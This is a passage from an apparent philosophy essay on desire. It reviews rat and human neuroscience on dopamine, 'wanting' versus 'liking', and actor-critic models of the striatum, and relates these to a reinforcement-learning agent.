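Neuroscientists can kill a group of neurons in a rat's brain, stimulate neurons through an electrode, or inject a drug into a small region, and then check which of desire's usual effects have changed. These experiments show whether one of desire's roles can change without the others in an animal. Saying that animals have desires is much less controversial than saying that the coin agent does.

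### Measuring pleasure in a rat

Researchers usually judge whether an animal enjoys something by whether it will choose it, consume it or work for it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that this method assumes animals always want rewards exactly as much as they enjoy them, so it couldn't detect a difference between the two.

Their alternative, the taste reactivity test, relies on facial expressions. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Similarly, rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape, shake their heads and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. The experimenters run a thin tube into the rat's mouth, deliver 1 milliliter of a solution over a minute, film the rat from below, and count the reactions in slow motion. The rat does nothing to get the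 taste, so the count doesn't depend on whether the rat would have worked for it.

Berridge calls what these reactions measure "liking". He calls the motivational pull of a reward, or of a cue that predicts one, "wanting" or incentive salience. The quotation marks show that these are technical terms. A rat can "want" something in this sense without having any thoughts about it.

### Eating without extra pleasure, and pleasure without eating

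An electric current in a rat's lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make it eat eagerly. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether the current makes food taste better by counting the rats' taste reactions while it was on. According to Berridge and Robinson, the rats showed no more pleasure reactions than usual and, if anything, more signs of disgust. Hunger and opioid drugs, by contrast, increase both eating and pleasure reactions. Tan concludes that the stimulated rats wanted the food but didn't like it. This slightly overstates the result, which shows only that the current increased eating without increasing pleasure.

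The opposite case comes from rats whose dopamine-releasing neurons have been killed by a toxin called 6-hydroxydopamine. Rats with severe damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless fed through a tube. In the 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson tested 12 rats that ate nothing on their own for more than two weeks after the injection. Eight of them had lost over 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, and three had lost over 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a nearby region central to research on reward.

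These rats made as many pleasure reactions to sugar as the control rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight rats with the greatest depletion in the neostriatum made more than the controls, averaging 5.9 reactions against 3.3, though the three with the greatest losses in both regions did not. Three rats is a small sample, but an earlier study with about 85% depletion had the same general result.

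Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the depleted rats' reactions were merely reflexes that reveal nothing about what a rat enjoys. A rat whose forebrain is disconnected from its brainstem still gapes at bitter tastes, but learning no longer changes its reactions. They gave the depleted rats a new sweet solution three times, each time followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats avoid whatever they have just tasted. The rats' pleasure reactions turned into disgust, as the controls' did. One of the three most depleted rats still made as many pleasure reactions as before, but all three showed more disgust. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats, also increased the depleted rats' pleasure reactions.

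These results are awkward for Schroeder's claim that the dopamine system is the common cause of desire's effects. The dopamine-depleted rats lost their drive to eat but kept their pleasure reactions and some ability to learn. Schroeder could reply that he never claimed dopamine was the only cause of pleasure. He could also say that learning to dislike a taste is different from learning to pursue one. Berridge and Robinson leave open whether depleted rats can learn new likes.

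### Hotspots for liking

Opioids affect pleasure more directly. Morphine increases rats' pleasure reactions to sweet tastes and reduces their disgust, even when researchers inject it only into the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. Berridge's group later found a "hedonic hotspot" in the front half of the inner shell, where opioids can amplify the pleasure of a sweet taste. Damage to another region, the ventral pallidum, can make rats react with disgust even to sugar.

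Berridge and Robinson write in their 2016 review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, that large, robust brain systems that include dopamine produce "wanting", while smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine produce "liking".

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist, is skeptical of the split. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that genes specify rewards as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and produces an emotion when the reward arrives. He considers this efficient, because a goal would be no use to an animal that wasn't motivated to seek it. This plausibly explains why wanting and liking usually occur together. But they can share an origin and still depend on different neurons, and the results from the depleted rats suggest that they do.

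### Working for a dose that feels like nothing

Human cases are especially useful because people can report what they feel. Tan describes a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues of hospitalized heroin addicts. Starting on Monday, the participants received the same dose of morphine each day, without being told how large it was. To keep getting it on Thursday and Friday, they had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, but not for salt water. Participants in a separate study said the 3.75 milligram dose gave them no pleasure and rated it as worthless.

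Tan argues that the participants weren't working because they enjoyed the thought of getting morphine, since they would then have worked for smaller doses too, and they didn't. It's harder to rule out a pleasure too slight to show up in the ratings. And if pleasure can be unconscious, as Carruthers thinks, participants could have had some even though they honestly reported none. Still, people in the study pressed a lever thousands of times for something they didn't report enjoying, which is a problem for the idea that we always work for things in proportion to how good we say they feel.

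It's less clear that dopamine explains the result. Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction says that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems oversensitive, so that addicts "want" drugs more and more without liking them any better. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) defends this theory against others that attribute addiction to habit, the misery of withdrawal, or poor impulse control. However, morphine is an opioid, and some researchers think that opioid use doesn't depend on these dopamine systems the way cocaine use does. Their latest review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026), argues that the theory covers opioids too, but acknowledges that this is controversial.

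In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat encountered a particular object. When the object was a rod that gave painful shocks, the rats repeatedly returned to it and shocked themselves. In a different setting, during fear training, the same stimulation made the rats more defensive instead. The effect of activating these neurons therefore depends on the situation.

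### The salt experiment

The results so far separate "wanting" from "liking". An experiment with salt separates "wanting" from what an animal has learned to expect, a distinction that matters more for comparisons with a critic.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever, with its own sound, always came just before water about three times as salty as seawater was squirted into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

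After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so these rats had never been in that state. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they kept ignoring the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more active.

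The rats had always found that solution disgusting. The experimenters didn't give them the salt again until later that day, and then the rats showed pleasure reactions to it 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Several days later, once their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

More than 80% of the rats also made pleasure reactions while the salt lever was out, before they had tasted any salt. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that an earlier salt experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking" either, because salt need increases both.

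Zhang and colleagues rely on amphetamine, which activates dopamine systems. In their experiment, rats received one cue, then a second cue just before sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally fired most at the first cue, which gave the rat the most information about what was coming. Under amphetamine, or weeks after a course of it, the response to the second cue was stronger from its first presentations, while the response to the sugar stayed the same. The rats approached the sugar dish much more during the second cue, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as the moment of strongest "wanting". They acknowledge that their conclusion is weaker if this assumption is wrong.

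### Is wanting the learned value?

In 2003, Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague suggested that "wanting" is the learned value V, the quantity a critic estimates. On this view, a cue attracts an animal because reward has followed it, and its attraction changes only when a TD error changes V.

This predicts that a rat newly in need of salt will still avoid the salt lever. Zhang and colleagues use a learned value of about −1.3 for an unpleasant salt cue in their simulations, and entering a state of salt need doesn't change that value because it produces no TD error. Suppose salt is now worth +1 to the rat and the critic's step size is 0.1. The first taste gives δ = 1 − (−1.3) = 2.3 and raises the value to −1.07. The lever's value would rise above zero only after eight tastes, but Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again.

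Zhang and colleagues propose that the animal computes the pull of a cue when it meets the cue, using both what it has learned and the state of its body. In their notation, the pull is

Ṽ(s) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′)

In these formulas, r is the learned reward, r̃ is that reward adjusted for the present state, and κ (kappa) stands for the relevant bodily need. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and r̃ equals r. For needs that make a good thing better or less good, the formula is r̃ = κr. Multiplying can't turn a bad thing into a good one, since with κ at 5 the salt cue would go from −1.3 to −6.5. The formula for such cases is r̃ = r + log κ. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the salt cue goes from −1.3 to about 0.31 and starts to attract the rat at once.

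A negative κ was another option, but it would reverse the order of preference. If an animal disliked three salt solutions to different degrees, the one it disliked most would become its favorite. Addition raises all three values together, so their order stays the same.

So the salt result favors Zhang and colleagues' account over the simple version of McClure, Daw and Montague's idea. It gives less support to the details of the Zhang formula, which fits partly because κ can be set large enough. Zhang and colleagues also say they haven't yet explained how a particular need comes to affect the right cues, so that a need for salt makes the salt lever more attractive but not the sugar lever.

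The rats could also have been planning. An animal that remembered that the lever meant salt, and could work out that salt would now be good, would go to the lever without new learning. Zhang and colleagues accept that some planning models could do this, but note that cue-triggered "wanting" fades almost as soon as the cue ends. In tests with amphetamine, rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pressed in bursts during a cue of about 30 seconds, then slowed down although the drug was still acting. A planner with a lasting goal wouldn't usually drop it each time a sound stopped. In other experiments, salt-deprived rats didn't work harder for salt until they had tasted it in that state, so whatever made the lever attractive doesn't seem to guide all their decisions.

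Even on Robinson and Berridge's account, the rat uses a kind of world model, because the lever brings back a memory of saltiness and the rat's current need gives that memory a new value. Zhang and colleagues compare their formula to looking one step ahead. The closest thing in an artificial agent is a planner that predicts an outcome and then evaluates it by the agent's current needs.

Dopamine's role here is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in rats' nucleus accumbens did not affect their appetite for salt, although shutting down the region itself reduced their motivation for it. This uncertainty doesn't affect the argument against identifying "wanting" with V, because that argument depends only on the rats' first response to the lever.

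### What follows for desire

The experiments show that different parts of one animal can fill different parts of desire's role:

| Manipulation | Pursuit | Pleasure reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Current in the lateral hypothalamus | More eating | No increase |
| Loss of dopamine | No voluntary eating | Normal |
| Morphine in the accumbens shell | More eating | More |
| Amphetamine | More response to cues for sugar | No increase |
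| Salt need | Approach to a cue the rat used to avoid | More |

One conclusion is that desire is distributed across brain systems. In a healthy rat, dopamine systems produce the motivation to seek sugar, other circuits produce the pleasure of eating it, and together these make up the rat's desire for sugar. On this view, a rat without dopamine has lost only part of that desire.

However, showing that two things can occur separately doesn't show that they were parts of a whole. Fear usually makes the heart race, and a drug can slow the heart without removing the fear, but few people would conclude that fear is partly in the heart. Pleasure could likewise accompany desire without being part of it.

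So one could conclude instead that "wanting" alone is desire and that liking usually accompanies it. The best evidence for this is that a rat without dopamine still licks its paws when someone puts sugar in its mouth, but will starve next to a bowl of food. It seems wrong to say that this rat still wants to eat. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* interprets Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory this way, with desire as a change in what attracts us, not a striving for pleasure.

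The rats that shocked themselves make this harder to accept. Like Radioman with his radios, they pursue something that they don't seem to want. Berridge doesn't identify desire with "wanting" either. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "wanting" from ordinary wanting, which rests on what we expect an outcome to be like, and say that the two usually lead us to the same goals. But an addict can "want" a drug that he doesn't want. If both count as desire, there is more than one state to locate even before we consider pleasure.

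Carruthers thinks pleasure is part of desire. On his view, when we imagine an outcome, we respond to it with some degree of pleasure, and that pleasure becomes part of how we represent the outcome. He thinks desires also include an automatic urge to act, but that this urge isn't what normally enters into our decisions. He could say that the stimulated rats had the urge without the rest of the desire.

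The taste tests don't refute him, because they mostly measure the rat's pleasure in what it is tasting, not in what it expects. They don't refute Smithies's theory either, because it concerns pleasure in what we imagine. The pleasure reactions to the salt lever, before any salt arrived, come closest to the kind of pleasure both theories require.

On balance, the rat experiments are evidence against the view that desire requires pleasure on getting what is desired. They don't show whether a desire is made up of several parts or is one thing that usually has several effects.

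### Why a reward-trained agent may have nothing like liking

The coin agent's reward affects it only through the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). In the pit example, δ was 0.93 although the agent had received no reward. A reward of 0.93 with no change in the forecast would have given the same δ and changed the policy in the same way. The value of δ alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent got something good or only expected it.

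None of the quantities in that formula behaves like "liking". The TD error is zero when the agent takes a coin it fully expected, but rats still lick their paws at sugar they have tasted many times. The value V is a forecast, so it is more like expecting sugar than tasting it. The reward r arrives at the right moment, but neither network receives it as input, so it fails Butlin's conditions for a good or bad feeling. The level also ends when the agent takes the coin, so there is no next step at which it could react.

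The coin agent also has nothing like salt need. Its critic has one set of weights and gives the same estimate for the same picture until learning changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues quote Peter Dayan and Bernard Balleine on how brains differ. An animal's learned responses to cues depend on how hungry it is, which is evidence against the brain having a critic with a single fixed mapping from situations to values.

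Engineers can build in some of what is missing. Suppose the coin agent's screen had a fuel gauge, which its policy and critic both took as input. If the tank had always been full during training and the agent had always lost points for picking up fuel cans, neither network would have learned anything about an empty tank, and the agent would probably keep avoiding the cans when it ran out. An agent with a world model and a rule that scores predicted outcomes by how much fuel it needs could go for a can the first time the gauge read zero. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* takes a related approach to modeling salt appetite. It gives a standard reinforcement learning agent a drive function that tracks how far the body is from its healthy balance.

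That would make the agent's pursuit of things depend on its needs, as the rats' did, but it wouldn't give the agent "liking". For that, the agent would need a state that responds to getting something and that researchers could change without changing how hard the agent pursues it. Designs that predict immediate reward separately, or that take past rewards as input, have a place where such a state might be. But training on a single number wouldn't obviously lead the agent to keep enjoyment separate from expectation.

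If desire is just "wanting", it doesn't matter that the coin agent lacks "liking". On the distributed view, the agent has fewer roles to divide among its parts than a rat does, because without "liking" only acting and learning remain.

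## Brain imaging and lesions of the striatum: the actor-critic comparison

Neuroscientists have also compared brains directly with actor-critic programs, asking whether one region evaluates while another selects actions. If so, animals share a basic design with the coin agent. Since few people doubt that animals have desires, studying them could show what that design implies about desire.

### From a balancing program to the basal ganglia

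In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described an actor-critic program that learned the pole-balancing task CartPole later copied. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) compares the critic in such a program to a chess coach. An early move can decide a game, but the result comes only at the end, when it is hard to tell which moves deserve credit. A coach can solve this problem by commenting on every move, as long as the comments are about the player's chances of winning and not just the pawn she has captured. The TD error gives the actor this kind of feedback.

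The comparison with brains began with Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia* (Joel, Niv and Ruppin, 2002) summarizes the findings. Early in training, the neurons fire a burst when the monkey gets a reward. Later they fire at the cue that predicts the reward instead of at the reward. If the reward doesn't come, their firing drops when it was due.

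The TD error, δ, behaves the same way. Suppose the reward is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before learning, the critic predicts 0, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 at the reward. After learning, the cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the cue. When the reward arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it is omitted, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Dopamine neurons project to the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia. These structures deep in the brain receive signals from the whole cortex and send signals back to its frontal part. Dopamine also affects how the connections from cortex to striatum change with experience, as the TD error changes an actor's weights. In 1995, Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that the striatum contains both an actor and a critic. The dorsal (upper) striatum has small patches called striosomes within a larger matrix. They took the striosomes to be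 part of the critic and the matrix part of the actor, and they matched each term of the TD error to a pathway:

- The reward, r, reaches the dopamine neurons from the lateral hypothalamus and excites them.
- The new forecast comes from the striosomes by an indirect route and excites them.
- The old forecast comes from the striosomes directly and inhibits them.

Joel and colleagues objected that the anatomy doesn't fit. In rats, striosomes have two-way connections with only a small group of dopamine neurons, and in primates there was no evidence that the connected neurons were in striosomes. The indirect route seems to start in the matrix instead. Timing is a problem too, because the direct signal probably arrives before the indirect one, which crosses at least two inhibitory synapses. The dopamine neurons would then receive the old forecast minus the new one. In the example above, the cue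 would produce −1 and suppress the neurons, but the recordings show a burst.

No other group of neurons in the striatum has two-way connections with the whole dopamine system either. The ventral (lower) striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, sends signals to most dopamine neurons but receives dopamine from relatively few. The motor part of the striatum has the opposite pattern. Joel and colleagues thought that the ventral striatum might still help shape the dopamine signal, since many of its neurons respond to rewards and to cues for them.

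Many later researchers adopted a version of the actor-critic model in which the ventral striatum learns values, dopamine neurons compute the TD error, and the dorsal striatum is the actor. *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates* (2021) still uses the older model, in which striosomes are the critic.

Even on the newer version, the critic, a single box in the engineers' diagram, corresponds to at least three brain regions. Takahashi and colleagues point out that a critic has two jobs, estimating values and computing the error, and that the actor learns from the error, not the values. They place the values in the ventral striatum and the error in two dopamine regions of the midbrain. Recordings from individual neurons are even harder to match to the diagram, since nearly every event in a task seems to activate some neurons in the striatum.

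### Choosing a picture and reporting the computer's choice

In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) tested the newer version by scanning people's brains. In one task, participants chose between two abstract pictures. One led to a squirt of fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30% of the time. On other trials, they chose between two different pictures that led to a tasteless liquid with the same odds. In the control task, the computer chose, and participants only had to indicate which picture it had picked.

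Both tasks require a critic, because both involve predicting juice, but only the first requires an actor that learns which picture to choose. The experimenters used a learning model to calculate the prediction error on each trial, then looked for brain areas whose activity varied with it. If juice is worth 1 and a participant has learned that a picture is followed by juice 60% of the time, getting juice gives an error of 0.4 and getting none gives −0.6.

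Participants chose the better picture 1.92 times as often as the worse one when juice was the reward, and showed no preference when it wasn't. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks. In the anterior caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, activity followed the error only when participants made the choice themselves. In the control task, where they didn't, the effect was absent even at a lenient statistical threshold, and the difference between the tasks was significant.

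This is the pattern the actor-critic scheme predicts, but it shows where learning signals appear, not where the brain stores a policy or whether either region is necessary for choosing. A scanner also can't distinguish striosomes from matrix. And the dorsal striatum might learn the value of each action, as a deep Q-network does, instead of storing a separate policy. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* used a task designed to separate errors about the values of situations from errors about the values of actions. After a correction for complexity, a model with only action values fitted people's choices about as well as one with both.

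### Silencing the striatum in rats

Experiments that switch a region off can show whether it is necessary. Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007), in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, trained rats in a Y-shaped maze that led to two boxes, one smelling of cocoa and the other of cumin. When a rat entered the cocoa box, the experimenters dropped half a piece of breakfast cereal into the box. The boxes swapped sides unpredictably. The rats had three daily sessions of 20 trials to learn which smell led to food, then a test session on the fourth day.

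The experimenters injected one of two drugs into either the ventral or the dorsal striatum. Muscimol temporarily silences neurons. AP-5 leaves them firing but blocks a major way their connections change, so it should prevent learning without preventing action. Some rats got a drug before each learning session and were drug-free at the test, while others got it only before the test.

| Drug and timing | Ventral striatum | Dorsal striatum |
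|---|---|---|
| Silenced during learning | Rats still impaired at the drug-free test | Rats near chance during learning, but good at the drug-free test |
| Changes in connections blocked during learning | Rats impaired at the drug-free test | No clear effect |
| Silenced only at the test | Mild impairment | Mild impairment |
| Changes in connections blocked only at the test | Normal accuracy, slower responses | Not reported |

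The experimenters used a drug to silence the dorsal striatum of six rats during learning. In the third session, these rats chose correctly on 54% of trials, barely better than chance. The next day, without the drug, they chose correctly on 83%. On the first five trials of that test they already matched the control rats, at 87%, so they had learned which box to enter while the drug kept them from showing it.

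In the actor-critic scheme, the actor holds the policy, and learning to act consists of changing it. If the dorsal striatum were the actor, silencing it or blocking changes in its connections should have prevented learning, but neither did. Atallah and colleagues therefore describe the ventral striatum as a "director" that learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum as the rat acts, without training it. They leave the critic's role to the dopamine neurons.

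The test session is comparable to the deletion test on artificial agents, but the rats' result differs from the coin agent's. Silencing the ventral striatum made rats that had already learned the task choose worse, so if the ventral striatum is a critic, it does more than train the policy. The effect was mild, however, as was the effect of silencing the dorsal striatum at the same stage. Atallah and colleagues suggest that consistent practice stores the skill elsewhere, probably in the cortex.

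Another experiment shows that the rats had to learn more than the value of each smell. The experimenters put some rats directly into the boxes, without letting them choose, and gave them cereal only in the one that smelled of cocoa. The rats learned the connection and later took longer to leave a cocoa box than a cumin box. But when they had to choose between the boxes, they got 55% right on the first five trials, compared with 50% for rats that had been exposed to other smells. An agent that looked one step ahead and compared the two values should have done well from the start.

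Atallah and colleagues injected the middle of the dorsal striatum, which probably affected both its inner and outer parts. Results differ in the part of the striatum that handles movement. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) trained rats to perform precise movement sequences and silenced one of the region's two main inputs. Silencing the input from the motor cortex prevented the rats from learning the sequences but had no effect once they had learned them. Silencing the input from the thalamus after learning disrupted the sequences, and the rats went back to pressing the lever the way untrained rats do. So learning and performance can also depend on different inputs to the same region.

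### Cocaine as damage to the critic

Takahashi and colleagues applied the actor-critic scheme to addiction. In their earlier experiments, repeated cocaine had changed how neurons in rats' ventral and dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum responded during decisions. They interpret this change as damage to the critic, which leaves the actor to learn and act without proper guidance, and they describe two ways the damage could happen that fit the data equally well.

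The formula for the TD error shows why such damage might matter. Suppose that the critic's estimates were all stuck at 0. Then δ = r + γ × 0 − 0 = r, the immediate reward. In the pit example, a successful jump would give a δ of 0 instead of 0.93. Falling in would also give 0 instead of −6.0, so the agent would no longer learn to avoid the pit. Taking the coin would give 10 every time, because no estimate would ever cancel the reward. Such an agent would learn strongly from immediate rewards and not at all from later consequences, which resembles the addicts' behavior that Takahashi and colleagues want to explain.

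This interpretation assumes the actor-critic map, so it can't be evidence for that map. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes independent evidence that the ventral striatum influences the dorsal striatum. Willuhn and colleagues measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues for the drug triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. When the experimenters damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral response on that side didn't develop. The ventral striatum might be training the dorsolateral part or, as Atallah and colleagues suggest, directing its activity in the moment.

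### Does the animal know what it is working for?

The coin agent can't respond to a change in what the coin is worth until it has learned from new rewards. Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an animal can respond to such a change without that learning.

Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats some. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets, so it can't learn from the taste that pressing now produces something unattractive. If it presses much less than rats whose pellets are still attractive, it must have combined two things it already knew: that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

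Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops when the pellets are devalued, and habitual if it doesn't. Suppose a press produces a pellet half the time and a pellet is worth 1. A goal-directed rat multiplies the chance of a pellet by the pellet's current worth, which gives 0.5 before devaluation and 0 as soon as pellets are worth nothing. A habitual rat has stored only the 0.5. Its first unrewarded press gives an error of −0.5, which lowers the stored value to 0.45 if the step size is 0.1. After ten unrewarded presses, it is still 0.17.

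According to *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior*, animals respond to devaluation early in training, but after many repetitions they continue the behavior regardless of changes to the outcome. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still expected the outcome but didn't form habits. Researchers associate goal-directed lever pressing with the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum, and *A neuronal activation correlate in striatum and prefrontal cortex* places it in the back of that region. *Safety out of control* also includes areas of the frontal cortex, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, in the goal-directed system, and describes other frontal areas that determine which system controls behavior.

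Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) found in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* that the contrast between these two parts of the dorsal striatum fades as training continues. *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to instrumental learning in the mouse* (2025) compared brain responses in ten mice before and after they had mastered a task with smells. The response on successful trials rose from 1.02% to 1.70% in the ventral striatum and from 0.55% to 0.94% in the dorsolateral part, where the increase fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. It hardly changed in the dorsomedial part. The ventral increase would be expected of a value estimate, whereas an error signal at the reward should shrink as the reward becomes predictable. However, these measurements may mix responses to the smell with responses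 to the reward.

These findings also change how to interpret the juice experiment. The caudate, where O'Doherty and colleagues located the actor, corresponds to the dorsomedial striatum in rats. Takahashi and colleagues limit the actor to the dorsolateral striatum because, they say, an actor-critic program can't make goal-directed choices of this kind. The region that looked most like an actor in the scanner may therefore belong to a system that also represents the goals of its actions. The critic's region doesn't look purely habitual either. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that planning with a model of the task affected both people's choices and the error signals in their striatum.

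Devaluation experiments come as close as any animal experiments to showing what a world model would contribute to desire. A goal-directed rat presses a lever because it knows that pressing produces pellets, so it has no reason to press once pellets lose their appeal. That knowledge makes its pressing a pursuit of pellets in particular. A habitual rat resembles Phong at the refrigerator. It keeps pressing, even though it might well leave the pellets uneaten if someone put them in front of it. On the action-based theory of desire, only the goal-directed rat's pressing expresses a desire for pellets.

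When damage makes a rat insensitive to devaluation, we can't tell from that alone which part of that desire it destroyed. The rat may have forgotten what the lever produces, have a damaged sense of what pellets are now worth, or be unable to combine the two when it acts. Only the second would clearly be a loss of desire rather than belief. Offering the rat pellets directly would help distinguish these cases, because a rat that refuses them still knows what they are worth.

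### Dopamine without value

The actor-critic comparison depends on dopamine carrying a TD error. According to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, many recordings support this, and so do experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons with light. Recent experiments suggest other functions for dopamine.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) trained thirsty mice to expect sweetened water a second after a half-second tone. The water came whatever the mice did, but over 800 trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived. A program that directly adjusted its policy fitted the learning of nine mice better than an equally complex program that learned values. The researchers then built a larger model without a value-learning critic. It compares how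 quickly the mouse got the water with how quickly it could have expected to. This comparison determines the direction in which the policy changes, and dopamine determines the size of the change.

To test this, they doubled the natural dopamine response to the water in some trials. One group of mice got the extra dopamine only when they had licked in advance, and another only when they hadn't. If dopamine signals success, extra dopamine after early licking should encourage it. Their model predicts the opposite, because a mouse that already licks in advance is near its best performance, so most surprising outcomes are worse than it expected, while a mouse that isn't licking will more often do better than it expected.

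Suppose the average error on trials with early licking is −0.1. If dopamine sets the size of the change, doubling the dopamine turns −0.1 into −0.2 and discourages early licking twice as strongly. If dopamine is the error, extra dopamine that adds 0.5 turns −0.1 into 0.4 and encourages early licking. The five mice that got extra dopamine after early licking ended up doing less of it than the six that got extra dopamine after not licking.

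Much stronger stimulation after early licking had the reverse effect, making four other mice lick more. Pairing a light with a natural-sized dopamine burst for five sessions didn't make the light trigger dopamine, but pairing it with a burst about five times as large as a normal reward response did. Coddington and colleagues note that researchers commonly use stimulation of that strength, so some of the causal evidence for the error account may reflect the effects of unnaturally large bursts. But their groups were small, and they studied one simple task in which the reward didn't depend on the animal's behavior.

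Coddington and colleagues also count the ventral striatum, usually assigned to the critic, as part of the actor. In the same mice, extra dopamine at the tone didn't change the licking rate on that trial, which stayed at 2.3 licks a second. That contrasts with the results on amphetamine and "wanting", although the team cautions that dopamine might affect behavior directly in other situations.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argue that some dopamine signals drive learning without encoding value. An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action its brain predicted. Suppose an animal goes left half the time when it hears a certain sound. When it next goes left, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a step size of 0.1 raises the predicted probability to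 0.55. After ten left turns in a row, it is about 0.83. The calculation doesn't include reward, so repetition alone would strengthen a wrong turn as much as a right one. Something else must first get the animal turning the right way, but the signal could then make the behavior a habit.

Dopamine also seems to respond to surprises unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was associated with reward. Release in both regions tracked errors in predicting the cues. After reward was introduced, release in the accumbens also reflected values that the rats could only have inferred. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction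 errors* (2019) reports that the firing pattern across a small group of dopamine neurons in rats showed which event the animal had mispredicted. A signal like this could train a world model as well as a critic.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time since the previous one. Mice rewarded every ten minutes would learn ten times as much from each reward as mice rewarded every minute, so both groups would learn the same amount in an hour. This challenges the TD account, in which each reward produces one update and more rewards in an hour normally mean more learning. The paper explains the result with a model in which dopamine supports learning backwards from a reward to its causes. A TD learner could produce the same pattern if its step size grew with the time between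 rewards, but the standard formula doesn't make it do so.

These results also affect Schroeder's theory, on which desires are whatever makes the brain's reward system produce its learning signal. If dopamine responds to errors about neutral sounds, not everything that drives the dopamine signal is something the animal wants. Schroeder could limit his theory to errors about reward. But if Coddington and colleagues are right, the dopamine signal doesn't distinguish success from failure, and he would have to identify the reward system with whatever compares actual with expected performance, which may not be a single system.

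### What the precedent supports

Houk and his colleagues took the actor-critic scheme from engineering and looked for it in the brain. A match would therefore show that brains and some programs solve a learning problem in similar ways. We could infer nothing about desire from it unless we already knew how desire was related to the scheme's parts.

It is also uncertain which component the ventral striatum corresponds to. O'Doherty and colleagues identify it with the critic, Atallah and colleagues with a director, and Coddington and colleagues with part of the actor. These can't all be right, at least for the same task, so someone who thinks a rat's desires lie in its critic can't say where in the brain they are.

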